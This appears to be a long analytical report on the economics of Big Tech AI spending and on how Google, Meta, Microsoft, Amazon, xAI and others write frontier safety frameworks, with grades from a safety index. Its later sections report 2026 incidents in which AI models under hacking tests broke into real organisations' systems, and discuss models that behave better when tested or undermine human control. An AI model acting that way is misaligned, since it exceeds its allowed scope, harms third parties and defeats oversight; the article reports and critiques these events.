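The most important assumption is how long the equipment lasts. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in October that about 65% of the company's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If the same split held for all four companies and the buildings lasted 20 years, depreciation would fall to about $91 billion a year and the break-even revenue to $182 billion. If better chips made the servers worthless after three years, depreciation would be about $170 billion a year and the break-even revenue about $340 billion.

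The companies also disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster development of AI. In the same month, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. A five-year life is therefore a cautious assumption for the whole $725 billion, but a fairly realistic one for the chips.

### Could ordinary growth pay for it?

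The third-quarter results give a rough answer. The last column shows each business's revenue increase over the same quarter of 2025, multiplied by four.

| Business | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth over a year | Extra revenue at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $52 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $62 billion |
| Microsoft's Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | $43 billion |
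| Google advertising | $82.0 billion | 11% | $33 billion |
| Meta, all revenue | $64.6 billion | 26% | $53 billion |

Together these businesses added about $243 billion of annual revenue in one year, five-sixths of the $290 billion needed to break even. Another year like it would take the total well past that figure. Amazon (2026) expects AWS to grow even faster, by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet cited customer demand when it first set its 2026 budget in February, and its backlog of signed contracts had reached $240 billion (*2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026).

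This comparison makes the companies look better than it should, because the same growth also has to cover the cost of the equipment they bought in 2024 and 2025. Some of the new revenue would have come without AI, and some has high costs. Excluding a large legal charge, Meta's expenses still rose by 36%, faster than its revenue. Google Cloud's total includes sales of its AI chips, which a customer may buy one year and not the next.

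Much of the cloud growth also comes from AI labs. Anthropic is among Google's largest cloud customers and has committed to using up to a million of its chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also pay AWS. The labs pay partly from their fast-growing revenue and partly with money from investors who expect extraordinary results, including Amazon and Google. So even if Jassy regards AI as an ordinary, though very large, business, he depends on customers who don't, and part of Amazon's cloud growth would disappear if investors lost faith in the labs.

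The spending becomes harder to justify if it keeps rising. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows down. If they spent that much every year for five years, their annual depreciation would reach $1 trillion, and on the same assumptions they would need $2 trillion of extra revenue, which is about as much as their total revenue today.

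Even $2 trillion is less than 2% of the world's economic output. Customers would presumably gain more from AI than they paid for it, but if they gained five times as much over five years, output would still grow by less than two extra percentage points a year. Satya Nadella's test is total growth of 10%. If AI became the largest software market in history, the companies could earn a decent return on spending a trillion dollars a year, even if AI changed society less than the Industrial Revolution did. Their budgets are evidence that they expect something very big, but the spending could be profitable without AGI.

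### Is it worse to build too little?

Executives usually defend the spending by comparing the risk of investing too little with the risk of investing too much. Sundar Pichai told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater", and that Google could use any extra capacity elsewhere in the business. Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk for Meta was having built too little if superintelligence arrived early. Jassy told investors in October 2026 that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that this was "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and Amazon could fund it.

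The argument is sound but limited. A company should build another data centre if the chance of needing it times the loss from not having it exceeds the chance of not needing it times the money wasted.

Two executives can sign the same data centre contract when only one of them believes in superintelligence, and an outsider can't tell from the contract which one does. Suppose the data centre would waste $1 billion if it sat idle. The first executive expects normal growth in demand. She thinks there is a 60% chance that customers will fill the building, in which case not having it would lose the company $1 billion in profit to a rival. Her expected loss is $0.6 billion if she doesn't build and $0.4 billion if she does, so she builds. The second executive doubts that ordinary customers will come, but sees a 10% chance of a race to superintelligence in which lacking the building would cost $20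 billion. His expected loss is $2 billion if he doesn't build and $0.9 billion if he does, so he builds too.

The numbers are invented, but the example also shows a weakness in the second executive's reasoning. If the prize is large enough, a tiny chance of winning it justifies almost any budget, so he needs some other reason to stop spending, such as running out of money.

The companies are now closer to that limit. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.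 In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling bonds and $12.4 billion by issuing shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026).

Alphabet has also committed to $1.08 trillion in future spending, running past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. This includes leases, energy and stock as well as data-centre equipment. Pichai's reassurance that Alphabet could find other uses for spare capacity was more convincing in 2024, when the company spent $53 billion a year and could slow down fairly quickly.

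The argument is also weaker for the industry as a whole than for a single company. If four cloud providers each build a data centre for the same customer because each fears losing it, three of the data centres will stand empty, even though each provider's decision can be reasonable on its own.

Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that there would be an overbuild, and that he was pleased to be leasing capacity for 2027 and 2028 because the construction would lower prices. In November 2025 he said he hadn't wanted Microsoft to get stuck with too much of a single generation of chips. Buyers reason this way about a normal technology. If AI were about to determine which company dominated the economy, having the computers first would matter much more than a discount in 2028.

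Microsoft's budget nevertheless grew by more than 40% in the year after those remarks. In October 2026 the company lowered its planned spending by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Nadella's caution is easier to see in the company's cash flow. Microsoft was the only one of the four whose operations brought in more cash than it invested that quarter, with $18.6 billion left over. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the surplus to continue, Martin (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. A very profitable software business makes such restraint easier, so the surplus is only modest evidence of a different view of AI.

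How a company uses its computers would be better evidence than how many it buys. If Google expected the first AGI to settle the contest, it would have good reason to keep its chips for its own researchers. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of Alphabet's July call with analysts, reports that the company gives frontier AGI development priority for chips over Search, YouTube and cloud customers. Yet Google also sells chips to outsiders and supplies computing to Anthropic, its direct rival. The priority may be real, but Google evidently doesn't think the race is so close or so decisive that it should stop helping a competitor. Zuckerberg, who wants labs to devote most of their computing power to serving people, has not published how Meta divides its own.

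### What do investors hear?

Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence on the October 2026 earnings calls and found none from Amazon or Google. Pichai told analysts to think of the investment as "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise". In an investor presentation earlier that year, Alphabet (2026) said that serving its users, business customers and developers required massive amounts of computing. It linked its progress in AI to "delivering tangible value to people in the products they use every day".

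Hassabis had written in August that AGI was close at hand. AGI also came up on Alphabet's July call with investors, so counting a single word understates how much the company tells them about it. But the company justifies its budget to them mainly by citing cloud contracts and users. Those reasons are easier to check than a claim that AGI is close, because an analyst can look up next quarter's cloud revenue.

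Meta is the exception. Zuckerberg's first sentence in the results that Meta (2026) published on 21 October was about "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone". The milestones he named were two product launches, Muse and Muse Wonder. Meta also told investors that Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, and that it expected to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It said Muse would then become profitable once its revenue had grown enough. Zuckerberg uses the word "superintelligence" with shareholders as he does with other audiences, but his case to shareholders depends on running costs and sales.

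American law partly explains why companies give investors precise figures for the next year but speak loosely about the next decade. Listed companies may not mislead investors about anything important, whether in an annual report, on a podcast or in a social media post. But courts usually treat vague optimism as sales talk that no sensible investor would rely on. An executive can say that superintelligence is in sight with little legal risk, while a false figure for capital expenditure could bring a lawsuit.

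The law also requires an annual report to describe the main risks of owning the company's shares. Under a 1995 act, meaningful warnings help protect a company from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, so lawyers have a reason to list many dangers. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies. The share that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, but attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI also grew. Many of the warnings were generic or gave little detail on how the company was reducing the risk. Most of the companies in such a sample use AI rather than build it, so the study is better evidence of how companies in general report AI risks than of what a frontier lab fears.

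The large developers' warnings from that period were similar. In their reports for 2024, Alphabet and Meta discussed harmful or inaccurate content, bias, intellectual property and new regulation, and Meta added that its AI investments might not pay off. Microsoft's report for the year to June 2025 discussed flawed algorithms, biased data and liability, and warned that poor practices by Microsoft or other companies could harm society. This last warning came closest to describing catastrophic harm, but it was too general to show whether Microsoft meant harms like biased hiring or harms like a pandemic. AGI had mattered more concretely to Microsoft's shareholders through the AGI clause in the OpenAI contract.

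An executive could sincerely fear human extinction and still approve a report that left it out, because disclosure rules concern losses to investors. A danger to the public belongs in the report mainly if it would also lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

This excuse is weaker for smaller losses of control that don't threaten humanity. If a developer's model attacked a bank as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer could face an expensive lawsuit, and investors would want to know about that risk. The annual reports for 2024 and early 2025 predate the attack. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta will publish their 2026 reports in early 2027, and those will be a fairer test of whether the companies treat a model that acts outside its instructions as a danger to their business.

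## Do the companies' safety frameworks match the way they describe AI?

Large technology companies write more openly about catastrophe in their frontier safety frameworks than in their annual reports. Amazon's framework includes measures for an AI that could fully replace human researchers, while Andy Jassy's shareholder letters focus on customers and returns. The frameworks are the closest thing most of these companies have to binding rules on dangerous AI, so they are a good test of whether a company that talks about superintelligence is preparing for it.

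### From Seoul to California

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024, four days before an international AI summit opened in Seoul. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit and four more have joined since. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were among the first sixteen, and Nvidia joined later. Apple, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent did not sign.

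The signatories promised to define the risks they would not tolerate and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google published its second version, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first, in the last week or so before the summit. xAI published a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a finished version within three months but published it after six.

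Before January 2026, a company could ignore its own framework without breaking a law. A Californian law that took effect that month, SB 53, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is a tiny amount for companies of this size. The law may also make frameworks vaguer, because companies' lawyers now have a reason to avoid specific promises that the state could enforce.

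### How the rules are supposed to work

Most frameworks follow the same steps. The company names a threat and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that threat much worse. It tests its models against the threshold and adds safeguards to any model that crosses it. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or, under the stricter frameworks, to continue training it.

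Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adopted in the first half of 2026, spells out these steps for hacking. One threat it covers is an AI that breaks into a company's network on its own. Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences, and gives the model ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and stops testing. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and does not deploy the model before finishing harder tests on realistic corporate networks. Meta confirms the rating if the model breaks all the way into even one of these networks without setting off an alarm. It may then release the model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.

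Ten tries make the first test quite sensitive. If the tries are independent, a model that has only a 13% chance of solving each puzzle on any one try will still reach 75%.

Meta's test for the safeguards themselves is looser. As an illustration, it would accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of requests related to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. If each trick independently has a 60% chance of working, someone who tries five has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. One unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and Meta may set a higher bar for more capable models. But two companies that follow the same steps could release very different models if they choose different thresholds.

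### Google's two kinds of threshold

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Google has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1 adds tracked capability levels, which come earlier and concern harm that is "significant" but not severe.

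A member of GovAI, an AI governance research group, welcomes this earlier warning in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but objects that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Testers would need that distinction because the tracked and critical levels for CBRN weapons are otherwise defined in almost the same way. California's law is more exact, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

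Google also recommends how securely developers should guard a model's weights at each critical level, using a scale from the research institute RAND. For misuse it recommends "Security Level 2+", which should stop disloyal employees and well-resourced criminals. Google accepts that a state might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but it argues that defenders could adapt and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and level 4 for one that automates it. It says level 4 must be "taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

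Version 3.1 merges the sections on AI research and misalignment, which makes sense because a model that does a lab's research would have many opportunities to undermine the lab's control. But Google also downgraded an important threshold from a critical level to a tracked one. In version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), this level applied to a model that understood its situation well enough, and was stealthy enough, that Google could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The wording is almost unchanged in version 3.1. Version 2.0 also had a second critical level, for a model that could undermine control even while people monitored its written reasoning. Version 3.1 has no equivalent, although this danger is why Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan want developers to keep a model's chain of thought readable.

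In other respects, Google has strengthened its commitments. It used to call its approach to misalignment exploratory, but it now promises regular risk assessments once a model reaches the tracked level. These include "high-risk" uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) had already extended the lab's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. It presented the framework as part of "the path to beneficial AGI".

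It is less clear who accepts the remaining risk. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google named three bodies that might approve its response to a dangerous model, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. In version 3.1, the decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI critic points out that Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

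Google has also dropped a sentence, included in version 2.0, saying it might put deployment or further development "on hold" until it had adequate safeguards. It still will not release a model outside the company unless it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Further development depends only on security, and Google can meet that condition by matching the security of comparable models. It may also treat a release as low-risk if a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a capability that is already public protects nobody. But if every lab reasons this way, the least careful developer's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

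### Superintelligence in Meta's rules

Meta opens its framework with its vision of "personal superintelligence" for everyone. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta defines loss of control as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI, and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

Meta concentrates on two abilities that people need to stay in control: judging whether a system is safe before they deploy it, and monitoring it afterwards. It doesn't try to list every catastrophe that might follow. For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it later does with customers. Meta would then have lost the first ability, even if the model had not yet harmed anyone. This approach is sensible because it gives engineers something to measure before a disaster.

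Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, oversees the process and approves deployments, with a director of alignment and risk working under him. Wang, who finds it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained self-improvement, is therefore in charge of deciding which models are safe. He also runs the labs that build them, which gives him a reason to want them released. In August 2026, Zuckerberg promised that independent directors would approve the criteria for releases. That would help, but the promise came after this version of the framework, which gives the board only general oversight.

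In its earlier framework, Meta wrote that if it could not reduce a critical risk, "we will stop development". The corresponding heading in the new table is "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may still continue only if its safeguards have reduced the risk, so this is not a complete reversal. The trigger is also stricter in one way. A model used to reach the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, whereas now it is enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. The response is weaker because Meta itself judges whether the risk is within "acceptable levels", whereas an outsider could establish whether it had stopped training a model.

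Meta has published some of these judgements. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* documents the model's tests and the decision to launch it. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta concludes that a stronger version, in which several agents work together, stays at the same risk level.

Meta's framework leaves out the danger that worries Zuckerberg most, the concentration of superintelligence in a few hands. It covers only catastrophes that are plausible, would be impossible without general-purpose AI, and are either immediate or impossible to reverse. A gradual accumulation of power by a company or government would probably not qualify. Meta leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes.

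### The other companies

The table shows the current rules at Google and Meta. For the other companies with a framework, it is based mainly on the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Company | Main risks covered | Loss of control | Internal use | Condition for halting | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Yes | High-risk uses | No outside release until the risk is acceptable; development depends on security | An unnamed "governance function" |
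| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes | Yes, with regular assessments | Development and release continue only if safeguards reduce the risk | Chief AI officer |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Only through autonomy | Tests begin during training | Pause in development and deployment | Senior executives |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | No | Tests begin during training, but the promise concerns deployment | No deployment | Senior executives |
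| Nvidia | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | No, though autonomy raises the risk rating | Development may pause | Pause "when necessary" | Internal reviewers |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes | Limits apply at deployment | No deployment if the model fails set tests | No clear procedure |
| Apple | No published framework | – | – | – | – |

Microsoft has the plainest rule on stopping. If it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, it says, "we will pause development and deployment" until it can. Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient, but the rule covers training as well as release.

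xAI is unusual in tying its thresholds to test scores. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, xAI uses MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and requires a dishonesty rate below one in two. A precise threshold has the advantage that other researchers can repeat the test. This one is also very lenient, because a model could lie in 49% of cases and pass. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that xAI has no procedure linking a failed threshold to a decision about deployment, which makes even its precise limits hard to rely on.

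Nvidia rates a model partly by its intended use and how much it does without supervision. This suits a company that sells components and treats AI as infrastructure, since the same model may be harmless in one customer's product and risky in another's.

Apple has no safety framework, which likewise fits its view of AI as a feature of its devices. Google has to test the Gemini models that Apple will build on, but those tests cannot cover everything Apple might let its assistant do with a user's messages, photos and payments.

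### Where would three companies stop an automated researcher?

Automated AI research is a useful test because Microsoft, Google and Amazon all have a threshold for it. Suppose each company has a model that gradually gets better at AI research.

At first the model writes most code as well as an expert and completes general tasks that would take a person several days. Microsoft would rate its autonomy as "high" and add safeguards to lower the risk to "medium". Google's and Amazon's rules on AI research would not yet require them to act. The best coding models of 2026 may already be close to Microsoft's threshold.

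Next, the model speeds up the company's research so much that its AI progress is substantially faster than in the past. This is Google's first critical level. Google would recommend level 3 security and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it released the model or used it internally to automate research. Google could continue training the model in the meantime.

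In version 2.0, Google gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. Now it refers only to "historical rates". If progress sped up by 30% a year, it would be 2.2 times as fast after three years. But a reviewer who compared each year only with the one before would see a 30% increase each time and might never call it substantial.

Finally, the model can do all the research without people. Microsoft would call this "critical" and pause if it could not control the risk. Google's second critical level applies when AI can do the work of "any team" of its researchers who improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google does not make clear whether "any team" means a single team or every team, and a model might be able to do the easiest team's work years before it could do the hardest team's.

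Amazon would act only at this last stage, when AI could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. It promises not to deploy such a model without adequate safeguards. That promise, like Hassabis's plan for tests before release, doesn't cover a model the company uses only internally to build its successor.

Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark about "self-improvement" suggests that Google may soon have to apply its first critical level, if it hasn't already. Outsiders can't tell whether a model has reached that level, which Google judges partly from its own records of how fast research is going. Google aims to inform governments only if a model at a critical level poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety.

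### Counting the promises

METR published its comparison of twelve companies' policies on 9 December 2025. All twelve had some deployment safeguards, and nine set capability thresholds. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the eight, but Amazon and xAI were not.

The count shows which subjects a company has addressed, but it is a poor guide to how strict the company is. METR credits Nvidia for a reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which leaves Nvidia to decide when a pause is necessary. METR gives Microsoft the same credit for a much firmer promise. The count also uses the previous versions of Google's and Meta's frameworks. METR had quoted Meta's old commitment to "stop development", and Meta might still qualify under the new text, but on a weaker basis.

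The Future of Life Institute reached a harsher conclusion seven months later. It found that Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this was happening before governments had put a durable alternative in place. Google's possible defence, given in its framework, is that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. That is a reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't explain why Google can't name the people who approve a release, since doing so wouldn't put it at a competitive disadvantage.

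### The safety index and its critics

The institute's index grades nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents and a questionnaire, which Google DeepMind and Meta answered but xAI and Alibaba did not. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the results. The table gives the grades for the large companies' labs, with Anthropic and OpenAI for comparison. The winter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

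| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's safety research, internal monitoring, and strategy for controlling AI far more capable than today's. It was the industry's weakest area. Meta scored an F even though it had just added rules on loss of control. The reviewers considered those rules an attempt, but not nearly enough.

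Alibaba had not published a framework, and its D- for frameworks largely reflects the rules that Chinese regulators impose on it. The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The institute's index does not grade Microsoft, Amazon, Apple or Nvidia.

Companies have said little in public about the grades. When a journalist asked about the winter edition, xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies", and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. In July 2025, Google DeepMind had objected more substantially to an earlier edition, telling the *Guardian* that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured.

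That objection is plausible. Reviewers can only grade what they can see, so a lab that does good work in private will score worse than one that publishes the same work. But Google can answer part of the objection by publishing more. For example, the reviewers could not work out which body at the company can halt a deployment independently of its executives, and only Google can disclose that.

A better objection is that the institute campaigns for a pause in advanced AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. A company could reasonably oppose the ban and still run careful tests. But these two indicators are too few to explain the gap between Google and xAI, and the experts set their own weights.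 Small differences, such as Google's fall from 2.08 to 2.01 on a scale of 4.3, mean very little. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is large enough to take seriously, and it is consistent with the company's handling of Grok.

### What the European code adds

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers who sign it a standard way to show they are meeting these duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

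Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories that August. Google signed while warning the code and the Act could slow the development of AI in Europe. Apple, Nvidia and the large Chinese companies were not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

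The chapter on safety is stricter than several of the companies' own rules. METR's excerpts show that signatories must consider the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also define measurable risk levels, and may continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. By signing, Amazon accepted wider duties than those in its own framework, which covers neither manipulation nor loss of control. xAI accepted a condition on development that METR had not found in xAI's framework.

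The Act applies to Meta's models despite the company's refusal, but Meta has to show in some other way that it complies. The refusal is only weak evidence that Meta cares less about severe risks. The company later added loss of control to its own rules, and its framework gets a better grade in the index than that of xAI, which signed the relevant chapter.

### Does talk of superintelligence come with stricter rules?

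The companies' safety frameworks match the way they describe AI to some extent. Google and Meta, which talk a great deal about AGI and superintelligence, have rules on more of the dangers such systems would bring. Both plan for a model that escapes human control, and both cover some uses inside the company. Amazon and Nvidia talk mainly about customers and infrastructure, and their frameworks address both points less fully.

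The companies' commitments on when to stop don't match the way they describe AI. In February 2025, Microsoft clearly promised to pause, while Satya Nadella was dismissing AGI milestones and before the company had a superintelligence team. Google and Meta weakened their wording on stopping while their leaders were becoming more confident that very powerful AI was close. California's law may partly explain the weaker wording, since both new versions came out after it took effect, but neither company needed to be vague about who decides to stop.

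At companies other than these three, ambitious language about AI is an even worse guide to the safety framework. Eddie Wu describes a route to superintelligence, but the institute found no published framework at Alibaba. Musk has warned of extinction for years, but xAI has one of the weakest frameworks of any large American developer. Outside pressure seems to explain the differences better. Amazon wrote a framework despite Jassy's lack of interest in catastrophe, because it had promised one in Seoul, and California and the EU now ask for more. Alibaba made no such promise and answers mainly to regulators in China.

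Demis Hassabis wants outside testing for the whole industry, but the framework at his company, Google, involves outsiders only where Google considers it necessary or appropriate. At all six companies with a framework, including Google, nobody outside the company can use the framework to stop a release.

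## What did the companies do when the risks became concrete in 2026?

In 2026 Google and Meta had to deal with incidents as well as write frameworks, because their models had entered other companies' systems during security tests. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By the end of September, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow the field down, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress, and six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump.

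### Break-ins during outside tests

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all use Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests how well AI models can hack. In such tests, models should attack made-up targets on computers that cannot reach the internet. Irregular left a connection open by mistake, and models from all four developers entered the systems of real organisations.

Gemini broke into real companies' systems three times during tests in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It had been given the task of getting information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. Google says that Gemini stopped each time once it identified the systems as real. The cybersecurity firm Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity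 test* reports. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but not the public. It confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Meta's case came out sooner. On 5 August the technology news site The Information reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and altered its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta confirmed a breach the same day and blamed it on an error by Irregular. It also promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts, Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

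| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A version of Gemini, not the latest | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Organisations entered | Three | One |
| Date of the break-in | May 2026 | Not given in Meta's statement |
| Irregular told the developer | Late July | Late July |
| Public learned of it | 18 September | 5 August |
| Who reported it first | *The Wall Street Journal* | The Information |
| Delay once the developer knew | At least seven weeks | About two weeks at most |
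| Explanation | Error in the test setup; the model stopped by itself and did no harm | Error in the test setup |

Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all the relevant labs in late July, which is the basis for the late-July date for Meta. Meta was much quicker than Google, but neither company spoke before journalists had the story. Anthropic, by contrast, described its own break-ins in a blog post in late July. OpenAI was also slow. Its agents hacked RubyGems, a service for software developers, in May, and it revealed this only around September.

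Google said it stayed silent because nobody had suffered any damage and because it did not regard the incidents as misalignment, since the model had stopped. The second reason fits how Google DeepMind's own safety researchers classify dangers. By Google's account, Gemini did what the test told it to do and did not know that the targets were real, which those researchers would class as a mistake rather than misalignment. But outsiders have only Google's word for what the model did and when it stopped.

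The second reason is less convincing. Airlines report near misses because the next one may kill somebody, and a break-in that does no harm can be just as informative. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to look for security weaknesses and report them, but the three companies had not invited Gemini.

The period before late July is more troubling than the wait for a press release. Gemini entered real companies' systems in May, during a test meant to find out whether it could do dangerous things, and Google didn't hear of it for about two months. Either nobody at Irregular noticed in that time, or somebody did and the news was slow to reach Google.

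These cases are still weaker evidence of runaway AI than the headlines imply. Reuters points out that OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, while Meta's model used access that people had left open by mistake. Irregular denied that Meta's incident involved any escape or sophisticated hacking. The Google and Meta incidents are mainly evidence of careless testing. Google says it has since worked with Irregular to change the process.

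### The staff letter

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that this could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would keep going. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

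The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the signatories' request as one for the ability to brake if necessary. They did not ask for a pause. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of their largest training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors copy its models. The signatories argue that somebody should work out how to verify such a limit before anyone needs to.

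The number of signatures rose from 1,134 to 1,293 within days. *Pacing the Frontier* does not give totals by company, but the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from 28 July:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

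The count is rough, because the blogger who made it searched the letter's web page for each company's name. Google as a whole also has many times more employees than the table shows. The letter had 1,224 signatures at about that time, which leaves at most about 130 from everywhere else, including Meta, Microsoft and several start-ups. So between about 200 and 330 signatories, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the total, worked for the large technology companies. The blogger found a substantial number from Meta and noted that xAI's staff were conspicuously missing.

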